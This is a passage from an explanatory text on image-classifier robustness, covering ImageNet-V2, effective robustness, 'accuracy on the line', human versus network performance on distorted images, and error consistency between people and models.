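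The five people practised on other validation images, with special exercises for difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys. They then labelled 1,000 images from each set in random order, typically spending 26 seconds on an image. They could consult 100 training photographs per class and a guide they had written. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent. AdvProp and FixRes are convolutional networks, the first trained partly on adversarial examples and the second on a billion Instagram images. The changes were calculated before rounding.

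| Participant | Original images | ImageNet-V2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | −8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | −5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | −5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | −0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | −0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | +0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | −0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | −0.7 |

No person's accuracy changed by as much as one point between the original and new images. High accuracy alone cannot explain this stability, because person A did worse than AdvProp and FixRes on the original images but better than both on the new ones.

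One reason for caution is that all five people were authors of the study. Another is that A, B and C had seen the test images while reviewing the labels, although they took a six-month break before the test. D and E had not seen the images, and their scores were just as stable. With 1,000 images per set, each score is uncertain by one or two points, which is small compared with the drop in the networks' scores.

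The new images are harder in the sense that fewer online workers select them at a glance. Trained people with enough time still label them as accurately as the old ones. The matching error that Engstrom and colleagues corrected for explains why the new set contains more of these images, but it doesn't explain why they are so much harder for networks than for careful people.

The experiment also gives a better human benchmark than the single labeller used for the 2015 claim. All five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015. By 2020, the best networks roughly matched the best people overall. But on the 590 object classes, which include no animals, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network scored 95% on the old images and 89% on the new ones.

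### Effective robustness

On new photographs, as on ImageNet-C, a higher score may only reflect higher accuracy overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to correct for this:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test score.

The prediction comes from a line fitted to standard networks. Suppose one network scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on ImageNet-V2, while another scores 90% and 76%. The line of Recht and colleagues predicts ImageNet-V2 scores of 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second. Subtracting these predictions from the actual scores gives the first network an effective robustness of +6.4 points and the second −3.7, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the new images.

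A method can raise effective robustness without being useful, by lowering accuracy on ordinary images more than on shifted ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images when a method is added to a network. For example, networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points in a test that scores a network by its worst answer among nearly identical video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

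Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Among standard networks, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained almost all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and about 95% of it on ObjectNet. New architectures were mostly more accurate on the new images only by as much as the fit predicted. Most methods designed to improve robustness also gave little or no effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond that prediction, on naturally collected images. Effective robustness to artificial distortions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. A network can therefore become much better at handling noise and blur and still lose as much accuracy on newly collected photographs.

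Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images gained none. Later image-text models such as CLIP had much higher effective robustness.

The amount of training data may matter less than what it contains. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of the ImageNet training set, some as small as 1/32 of the original. Networks trained on smaller subsets were less accurate, but they stayed on the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on new images.

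Accuracy on a new test set does not always rise linearly with ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-A, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The slope changes at that level because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

### Accuracy on the line

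Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the relationship also holds for other tasks in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to vision transformers, and compared their accuracy before and after a shift in the data. They found close linear relationships for satellite photographs from later years, objects rendered under new lighting and several versions of CIFAR-10. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, longer training or more data of the same kind only moved models along the line.

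The lines fit best after a change of scale. Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, but a straight line can leave that range. The line of Recht and colleagues, for example, predicts a negative accuracy on the new images for any network that scores below about 18% on the old ones. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

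Recht and colleagues had already shown how a line on this scale could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty t, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and a network with skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t). Averaging over all images gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, μ rises and σ stays the same, so every network falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The real scores come close to this. AlexNet falls by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36, so PNASNet's smaller loss in percentage points does not make it more robust by this measure. Uniformly harder images can produce a slope above 1 in percentage points.

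### The Gaussian explanation

The difficulty model assumes that the same images are hard for all networks. Miller and colleagues offered another explanation that doesn't need this assumption. Their model has two classes of points in d-dimensional space, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, centred at m for the first class and −m for the second. A linear classifier uses a direction w, of length 1, and labels a point x with the sign of w · x. Its accuracy is Φ(w · m / σ), which is w · m / σ on the probit scale.

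Now let the data shift. The centre m becomes a·m + b·r, where r is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes c·σ. The new accuracy on the probit scale is

(a / c) · (w · m / σ) + b · (w · r) / (c · σ).

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it. The product w · r is typically around 1/√d, or about 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions, so the second term is close to zero. All the classifiers then lie close to one line with slope a/c, however they were trained. If a is 0.7 and c is 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops from 2 to 1.4 on the probit scale, or to about 92% accuracy.

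Real photographs are far more complicated than two round clouds, but the model predicts when the line should fail, and Miller and colleagues tested one of those predictions. The line depends on the clouds keeping their shape. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Gaussian noise that is independent at every pixel adds the same variation in all directions, which changes the clouds' shape. The noise therefore does the most harm to classifiers that rely on directions in which photographs normally vary little.

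On CIFAR-10 images with this kind of noise, the line explained 44% of the variation between models. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, the line explained 93%.

The model also assumes that the classifier is independent of the direction of the shift. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the shift based on the network. Extra training data can also break it if the data contain information about the shift. This helps the network and is one way it can score above the line.

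### Where the relationship fails

Accuracy can fall sharply on new images. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a new hospital, where staining and scanning differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between 50%, the level of guessing, and 95% on the new one. For wildlife photographs, the relationship between accuracy on familiar cameras and accuracy on new ones differed between networks first trained on ImageNet and those trained from scratch.

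The usual test sets may make the linear relationship between accuracy on old and new images look more general than it is. A network may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in its training and test data but fails elsewhere. If the shortcut still works in the new images, relying on it does not hurt the network's accuracy, and the best networks on the old set stay the best on the new one. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the linear relationship disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they examined still showed the relationship, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a network avoids shortcuts.

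An average can also hide a group of images on which better networks do worse. Suppose network B beats network A on ordinary images, and both are then tested on 100 shifted images. On 60 of them, A gets 40 right and B gets 36. On the other 40, A gets 10 right and B gets 30. B gets more right overall, 66 to 50, even though it does worse on the larger group.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. They recorded which images each of hundreds or thousands of models got right, then used a program to select images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total. For wildlife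 photographs from a new camera, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 over a subset of 1,000, which included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

A program that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Taking the images that models most often got wrong did not produce a strong negative correlation, so general difficulty or wrong labels cannot explain the result. It is less clear what the chosen images have in common. One group of lung conditions was only modestly more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in all the X-rays (61%). The subsets also varied widely in size, and in a set of drawn objects the program found a clear negative correlation for only about 6% of the images. The study did not include ImageNet, so it doesn't show whether ImageNet-V2 contains such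 a subset.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship when the data contain many features irrelevant to the task. More data did not solve the problem and could make it worse. ImageNet has some wrong labels too, but models trained on it still follow the line closely on ImageNet-V2, so label errors alone are evidently not enough to break the relationship.

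### What kind of progress was it?

From AlexNet to PNASNet, top-1 accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old validation images and by 28.2 points on ImageNet-V2. None of these networks could have been tuned to the new images, so the later networks really are better at recognising the kind of photographs that ImageNet contains.

Robustness improved much less than accuracy. Up to 2020, standard networks lost about as much accuracy on new photographs as their ImageNet scores predicted, while trained people lost almost none. A higher ImageNet score was therefore a good reason to choose one network over another for ImageNet-like photographs. For images from a new hospital or camera, choosing a network requires testing on those images, with separate scores for the groups that matter.

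## Do people cope better with the same distorted images?

People recognise objects in noisy, blurred and rotated pictures far better than convolutional networks developed between 2012 and 2017, but they do little or no better when only the colours change. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) found that even children aged four to six are on average more accurate than these networks on strongly distorted pictures. Some later models, trained on up to 3.6 billion images, match or beat adults on several of the same tests.

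It is difficult to calculate how many mistakes even a perfect observer would make under heavy noise, so Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, compared networks with a second visual system, people. When people recognize a distorted image, the information needed to recognize it must still be there. Their failure is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because networks trained on uniform noise can outperform people on images with that noise.

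### The 16-category method

For their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues ran twelve laboratory experiments with 82,880 trials in total. They first had to give people and networks the same task. A person normally calls a German shepherd a dog, but a network trained on ImageNet chooses among about 120 breeds. The researchers therefore grouped some of the ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories: five kinds of animal (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five kinds of vehicle (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard).

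To get a network's answer, they added up its softmax values within each category:

P(dog) = Σ p(k), with the sum running over all ImageNet classes k that are kinds of dog.

The network's answer was the category whose classes had the highest total probability. Suppose a network assigns 0.30 to one kind of truck and 0.15 to each of three breeds of dog. Its top ImageNet class is the truck, but its answer in this task is "dog", with a total of 0.45. The researchers ignored classes that belong to none of the 16 categories.

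People sat in a dark room with their heads on a chin rest. In each trial they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds (ms), then saw the picture for 200 ms, too briefly to look around it. A patch of random noise, called a mask, then replaced the picture for 200 ms. After that, they had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, guessing if unsure. Later stages of the brain's visual system send signals back to earlier ones, while the networks in the study process an image in a single forward pass. The mask came straight after the picture to limit this feedback as far as such an experiment can.

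Five or six people took part in most of the experiments, and nobody saw the same picture twice in one experiment. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, which favoured the networks because they had already trained on the undistorted versions.

### Accuracy by type of distortion

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, three convolutional networks from 2014 and 2015. People did better than the networks, by a margin that depended on the distortion.

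| Change to the image | What it does | Human lead |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes the colour | About none |
| Opponent colours | Swaps each colour for its opposite at the same brightness | About none |
| Low contrast | Moves every pixel towards mid-grey | Small |
| Power equalisation | Gives all images the same mix of coarse and fine detail | Small |
| Phase noise | Randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up the image | Small |
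| Uniform noise | Changes each pixel's brightness at random | Large |
| Low-pass filtering | Blurs the image | Large |
| High-pass filtering | Keeps only fine detail, such as thin edges | Large |
| Rotation | Turns the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Large |
| Eidolons (three versions) | Scrambles the image somewhat like objects seen from the corner of the eye | Large |

An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), gives exact figures for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19. The next table shows percentage accuracy on greyscale pictures at 30% contrast. A noise width of 0.1 means that each pixel's brightness can rise or fall by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

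| Observer | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | −5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | −45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | −47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | −50.7 |

People were less accurate than VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on pictures without noise, so their lead on noisy pictures doesn't come from being better at the task in general. Human accuracy fell to about 46% at a noise width of 0.35, while the three networks fell to that level at widths between 0.06 and 0.10.

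On the version of eidolons that best preserves local detail, the gap between people and networks was largest at a medium distortion strength, where people scored 75.3% and the networks averaged 38.3%. On low-contrast images, people did better than AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not better than VGG-16, which still got 17.5% right at 1% contrast, when people were guessing.

### Networks that answer "bottle"

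As the noise grew stronger, the networks' mistakes became less varied. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of all pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%. In the 2018 study, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture under strong uniform noise and "dog" or "bird" under phase noise. The test contained equal numbers of pictures from each category, so a network that always answers "bottle" scores no better than one that guesses at random.

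Geirhos and colleagues measured this narrowing with the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i), with the sum running over the 16 categories.

Here p(i) is the share of answers that fall in category i. Entropy is 4 bits if an observer gives all 16 answers equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. AlexNet answered "bottle" 92% of the time, so its entropy was at most about 0.7 bits. The entropy of people's answers stayed close to 4 bits, even when many of those answers were wrong.

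The categories the networks predicted most often differed between networks and between distortions, and the number of training images per category did not fully explain these differences. The networks' softmax values were also little help in detecting errors. At some of the stronger noise levels, confidence rose again in all three networks in the 2018 study.

The researchers also tried to make a network's answers more varied by flattening its softmax values and drawing answers at random in proportion to them. When ResNet-50's answers were as varied as people's, its accuracy at a noise width of 0.1 fell below 10%, compared with 75% for people. The network's second and third choices therefore held little useful information about the object. In the 2017 version, Geirhos and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that a network may treat noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people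 see it as a layer in front of the object.

### Noise and blur at two viewing times

Dodge and Karam found similar results with a different method. In their first study, 15 online workers sorted pictures of dogs into ten breeds, with no time limit and with sample photographs on the screen. They excluded one worker who had scored 8% on clean pictures. The others were about as accurate as the networks on clean pictures and much more accurate on pictures with strong noise or blur. They were more accurate even than networks further trained on noisy or blurred pictures. Blur lowered people's accuracy faster than noise did, while noise lowered the networks' accuracy faster than blur did.

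Dodge and Karam (2017) repeated the comparison in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, showing each picture for only 100 ms to keep people from studying it piece by piece. They used easier categories, such as butterfly, elephant and flamingo. Eight people got 99.3% of the clean pictures right, and again did far better on distorted pictures than networks trained only on clean ones. After further training on distorted pictures, the networks came close to human accuracy at most distortion levels, but people were still more accurate at the strongest levels.

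Both studies showed each picture at its strongest distortion first, then at weaker levels until the observer got it right, and counted all the remaining levels as correct. This method rewards varied guessing. With ten breeds and five levels, a person who guesses at random would get credit for 41% of the pictures (1 − 0.9⁵) by the fifth level, whereas a network that always names the same breed would get 10%. The strongest level does not have this problem because it comes first, so the human lead there is the most reliable result.

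People also do much better than networks on some altered faces. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, compared people with AlexNet and VGG-19 on photographs of ten celebrities. People and networks both scored almost perfectly on slightly blurred faces (97.1% and 96.7%). When the researchers also swapped light and dark, as in a photographic negative, people scored 69.8% and the networks 24.2%. On faces reduced to pure black and white, the scores were 76.2% and 37.5%. The two networks date from 2012 and 2014, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of 2025.

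### Are people robust only because they have seen more?

Dodge and Karam objected that the 2017 study by Geirhos and colleagues gave people an unfair advantage, because its networks had trained only on clean pictures, whereas people have seen fog, snow and blurry photographs. Geirhos and colleagues replied that hardly anyone can have practised on eidolons, yet people did much better than the networks on those too. But people might still be robust because they have seen so much, even if none of it looked like an eidolon. If so, young children should be much less robust than adults.

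Huber and colleagues tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. In their version of the 16-category task, each picture appeared for 300 ms, and participants answered in their own time by pointing at an icon on a sheet of paper. The children played it as a game, earning stars for correct answers. One group saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise and another saw eidolons. The table shows percentage accuracy at each noise level, measured as the share of pixels turned black or white. VGG-19 and the ResNeXt network were trained only on ImageNet.

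| Observer | No noise | 10% | 20% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | 70.6 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 30.6 |
| Children aged 7–9 | 90.7 | 70.7 | 66.1 | 45.4 |
| Adults | 95.8 | 83.8 | 71.7 | 52.9 |
| VGG-19 | 97.5 | 15.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| ResNeXt | 98.8 | 70.0 | 28.8 | 7.5 |

The youngest children were much less accurate than adults even on undistorted images, partly because they did not know all the categories. They recognised only 36% of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. ResNeXt was ahead of these children at 10% noise but well behind at 20% and 35%. On eidolons, it was far ahead at the mildest distortion (90% against 64%) and slightly behind at the two stronger levels.

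To compare experience, Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen. Eyes move in jumps, and each pause between jumps, called a fixation, is a little like a still photograph. An average five-year-old has been awake for about 99.4 million seconds and makes about 2.56 fixations per second, which gives 254 million fixations. Neighbouring fixations often show almost the same scene, so the researchers counted only one in every 3 or one in every 24 as a new image, which gives a total of between 10.6 and 84.8 million images.

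Networks go through ImageNet's training images many times. Counting repeats, VGG-19 processed 94.7 million images and ResNeXt 115.2 million, both more than the higher estimate for the child. Yet on the two stronger levels of each distortion, the youngest children averaged 43% accuracy, ResNeXt 28% and VGG-19 13%.

This comparison depends on whether repeated images count. Without repeats, the networks saw 1.28 million images, far fewer than even the lower estimate for the child. But small children mostly see the same rooms, people and toys, so many of their images are near-repeats too.

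Comparing children with adults avoids the problem of comparing children with machines. Between the age of five and adulthood, the estimated number of fixations grows eightfold, to about 2 billion. Over the same period, by the study's figures, accuracy on the more strongly distorted pictures rises from 59% to 69% of accuracy on undistorted ones. More experience may therefore help, but most of the robustness is already present at five. Huber and colleagues call the youngest group's robustness essentially adult-like, which seems to overstate it for the strongest distortions. At 35% noise, these children kept 43% of their accuracy on clean pictures, while adults kept 55%.

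Other research on children is also mixed. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites evidence that recognition in clutter, noise or unusual lighting does not reach adult levels until at least age ten. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested three- to five-year-olds on objects shown for 100 to 300 ms, with a mask before and after each one. According to Temple University (2025), the children still did better than leading vision models, except those with more visual experience than a person could ever get.

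The number of images a person has seen therefore can't fully explain the difference, but the kind of experience may matter. Children see continuous scenes, choose where to look and can touch what they see, while a network is trained on unrelated photographs from the web. Evolution may also have prepared the human visual system for changes in light and distance. Huber and colleagues discuss these possibilities, but their experiment can't separate the effects of experience and evolution.

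### Is the comparison fair?

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a failed test does not always reveal a missing ability. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their clumsiness affects their performance (what they do) and hides their competence (what they know). Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

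The short viewing time and the mask impose machine-like limits on people, but imperfectly, because a mask may not stop all feedback in the brain. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) adds that viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network that processes each image in one pass. But more time would probably increase the human lead. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw a picture for 100 ms reached 92% of the accuracy of people who saw it for two seconds. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* notes that difficult images also take longer to recognise, so a time limit probably reduces people's accuracy more on distorted pictures than on clean ones.

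The 16 categories could put the networks at a disadvantage, since the networks had learned 1,000 classes and adding up softmax values favours categories with many classes. A network that gave every class the same value would answer "dog" because ImageNet has so many breeds. This may have contributed to VGG-16's preference for dogs, but it can't explain "bottle", which covers only a few classes. The ResNet-50 networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained directly on the 16 categories avoid this problem, and the one trained only on undistorted pictures still did worse than people on distorted ones.

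Choosing test images by human performance can make people and machines appear to differ when they don't. In a 2016 study, Ullman and others cropped or shrank photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points but machine accuracy by only 14, and Ullman's team concluded that human vision relies on features that the machines lacked. Funke and colleagues repeated the search but selected the crops by a convolutional network's performance. The network's score for the correct class then fell by 99 points at the last step, so it was as sensitive to small reductions as people were, but on different crops.

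This problem hardly affects the 2018 study, which drew its pictures at random. It matters more for the study of children, because Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. Even so, the networks got 96% to 100% of these pictures right before distortion, so the selection did not obviously disadvantage them at the start.

Eyesight is harder to rule out as a cause. The eye blurs very fine detail before the brain receives it, while a network gets every pixel exactly. Firestone suggests that networks may learn to rely on fine patterns that people can barely see, and that noise disrupts those patterns most. Firestone cites experiments in which adding a human-like fovea (the sharp centre of the retina) or a layer that imitates the first visual area of the brain made networks more robust. If this is right, the difference may lie in an early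 stage of vision rather than in how people and networks represent objects. This would help explain the gap in accuracy, but a network without these additions would still fail on noisy pictures.

Critics also worry that such comparisons overestimate human ability, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". The experiments described here largely avoid it because they measured people's accuracy instead of assuming that people would be right. At 35% salt-and-pepper noise, for example, adults got almost half of the pictures wrong.

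The results come from particular networks after ordinary ImageNet training, so they don't show what convolutional networks can learn to do. Small convolutional networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone gave this as an example of a difference between people and networks that seemed to remain under a fair test. Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on such problems, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 examples.

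## Do people and networks make mistakes on the same images?

People and convolutional networks mostly fail on different images, even when they get about the same number right. Networks with very different designs tend to fail on the same images as each other. By 2021, a few models trained on far more images than ImageNet contains had matched or passed people's average accuracy on distorted images. But researchers have not yet found a model whose mistakes match people's as closely as one person's match another's.

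### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose a person and a network each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. They may miss the same 20 pictures, or the network may miss 20 that the person finds easy. Both are 80% accurate either way, but we can use the network's mistakes to predict the person's only in the first case.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this overlap with error consistency. It is an application of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. The observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree on some images even if their mistakes were unrelated:

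expected agreement = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 80% of the images, the score is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Out of 100 images, they both miss 10, compared with an expected four if their mistakes were unrelated. The score would be 1 if they missed exactly the same images, and −0.25 if they never missed the same one.

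The measure does not account for which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person labels a blurry cat a dog and a network labels it a bottle, the measure counts them as agreeing.

A low score is also more informative than a high one. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result, so identical answers do not prove identical methods. But if people agree with each other well above chance on a set of pictures and a network hardly agrees with them, the network is probably using a different method.

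### Networks resemble each other more than they resemble people

The 2020 study compared people with 16 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using three kinds of altered image: cue-conflict images (the shape of one object with the texture of another), line drawings made by an edge detector, and black silhouettes. Ten people had sorted each set into the usual 16 categories, seeing each image for 200 ms.

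On the cue-conflict images, the average error consistency was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. It was 0.080 between AlexNet and a person, although AlexNet is far less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Networks with better ImageNet scores were more consistent with people on silhouettes, where ImageNet accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation in error consistency, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the more accurate networks were less consistent with people, but only two people took part in that comparison.

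In all three experiments with altered pictures, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. The highest agreement score, 0.793 on line drawings, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have very different numbers of layers and connect them differently.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the visual areas of the primate brain. It is recurrent, meaning it feeds some of its outputs back in and processes them again. CORnet-S did very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Yet its error consistency with people on cue-conflict images was only 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's. Its consistency with ResNet-50 was much higher, at 0.711.

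### A larger comparison in 2021

The twelve distortion experiments of 2018 showed different pictures to different people, so researchers could not use them to compare mistakes picture by picture. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated all twelve in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, this time showing the same pictures to several people. They added sketches, pictures repainted in artistic styles and the three sets from the 2020 study, for a total of 17 datasets and 85,120 trials from 90 people.

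Of the 52 models tested, 24 were standard convolutional networks. The rest included vision transformers and networks trained without labels, on adversarial examples, or on very large image collections. The averages exclude undistorted images and any distortion level at which people scored below 20%.

In the table, BiT-M and SWSL are methods for training ordinary convolutional networks on much more data, and ViT-L is a large vision transformer. Accuracy is the average over all 17 datasets.

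| Model | Training images | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| ResNet-101, BiT-M | 14 million | 67.2 | 0.252 |
| ResNeXt-101, SWSL | 940 million | 69.8 | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
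| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

ViT-L and Noisy Student were more accurate than people on average, Noisy Student by a wide margin. But Wichmann and Geirhos point out that none of the 52 models came close to people's accuracy on blurred images.

The gap in error consistency was much larger. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, even the best models reached only about half the level found between two people. Noisy Student and people were both right or both wrong on 76% of the pictures, a higher share than for any other model. But an observer who is right most of the time will agree with people on many pictures by chance. Error consistency corrects for this, and on that measure Noisy Student scored lower than an ordinary ResNet-50.

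### Twelve datasets and five

Averaging over all 17 datasets obscures two different patterns. On five of them (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), people were more accurate than the models. On these datasets, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. Models trained on large datasets scored higher on both measures, with CLIP scoring highest, followed closely by the two SWSL networks.

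On the other twelve types of altered image, which include uniform noise, low contrast, rotation and eidolons, the best models were more accurate than people. More accurate models were no more consistent with people in which images they got wrong, and the gap in consistency stayed large. A network can therefore learn to classify noisy images accurately without making mistakes on the same ones as people.

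Sketches gave the most encouraging result. Most of the models made much the same mistakes on them, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers and whether or not they had learned from labels. But Geirhos and colleagues identified CLIP and SWSL as among the first models whose mistakes on sketches were closer to people's than to those of standard networks.

The training images seem to matter more for this agreement than the network's design. On sketches, ResNet-50's error consistency was 0.74 with VGG-16, 0.67 with a small vision transformer, and only 0.44 with a copy of ResNet-50 trained on artistically repainted images. On line drawings, the same three scores were 0.68, 0.41 and 0.10. One possible reason is that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. On silhouettes, however, training on the repainted images made almost no difference (0.67, compared with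 0.71 for VGG-16).

### What made some models more like people?

Training on more images had the clearest effect on accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a regression to the 52 models and found that those trained on more than the standard ImageNet set were more accurate on distorted images, by far more than chance would explain. They were also more consistent with people. But the regression doesn't distinguish between training on 14 million images and 940 million, and the models trained on more data often differed in size and training method too.

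The two versions of ResNet-50 in the table are easier to compare because they share an architecture. The version trained on 940 million images instead of 1.3 million was almost 12 points more accurate, but its average error consistency was only 0.003 higher.

Training without labels made little difference. Three networks trained by one such method, SimCLR, did do unusually well on noise, low contrast and pictures reduced to fine detail. But SimCLR heavily alters its training images, with changes such as blur and different colours. Networks trained with labels on images altered in the same way did just as well, so the advantage came from the alterations.

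CLIP had the highest error consistency, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student had a similar number of images but one of the lower scores. The comparison is imperfect because Noisy Student learned from labels that another network generated, while CLIP learned from text on the web.

Better labels might also have helped CLIP, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong by one estimate. To test this, the researchers had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images, then trained one ResNet-50 on CLIP's top answer for each image and another on its full list of probabilities. Neither was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. But these networks agreed with the official validation labels only about 64% of the time, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50, so CLIP's labels may not have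 been better than the originals. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that label errors reduce robustness.

That left CLIP's training task of matching images with text. A version of CLIP trained on the same task, but built on a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer, did poorly on almost everything except pictures reduced to fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the combination of task and architecture mattered, since neither was enough on its own. CLIP had also probably seen greyscale and low-contrast photographs among its 400 million training images, so some of these distortions were more familiar to it than to a network trained on ImageNet. Researchers later built tests such as LAION-C for models trained on web images.

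Training on adversarial examples made networks worse at recognising distorted objects, but it also made their mistakes slightly more like people's. The study included five versions of ResNet-50, trained against attacks of increasing strength. Average accuracy over the 17 datasets was 54.5% without such training. It hardly changed with weaker training, but fell to 50.1% with the strongest. Over the same range, error consistency with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240. Geirhos and colleagues also found that stronger training made the networks more sensitive to random distortions, and that turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

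### How far can the scores be trusted?

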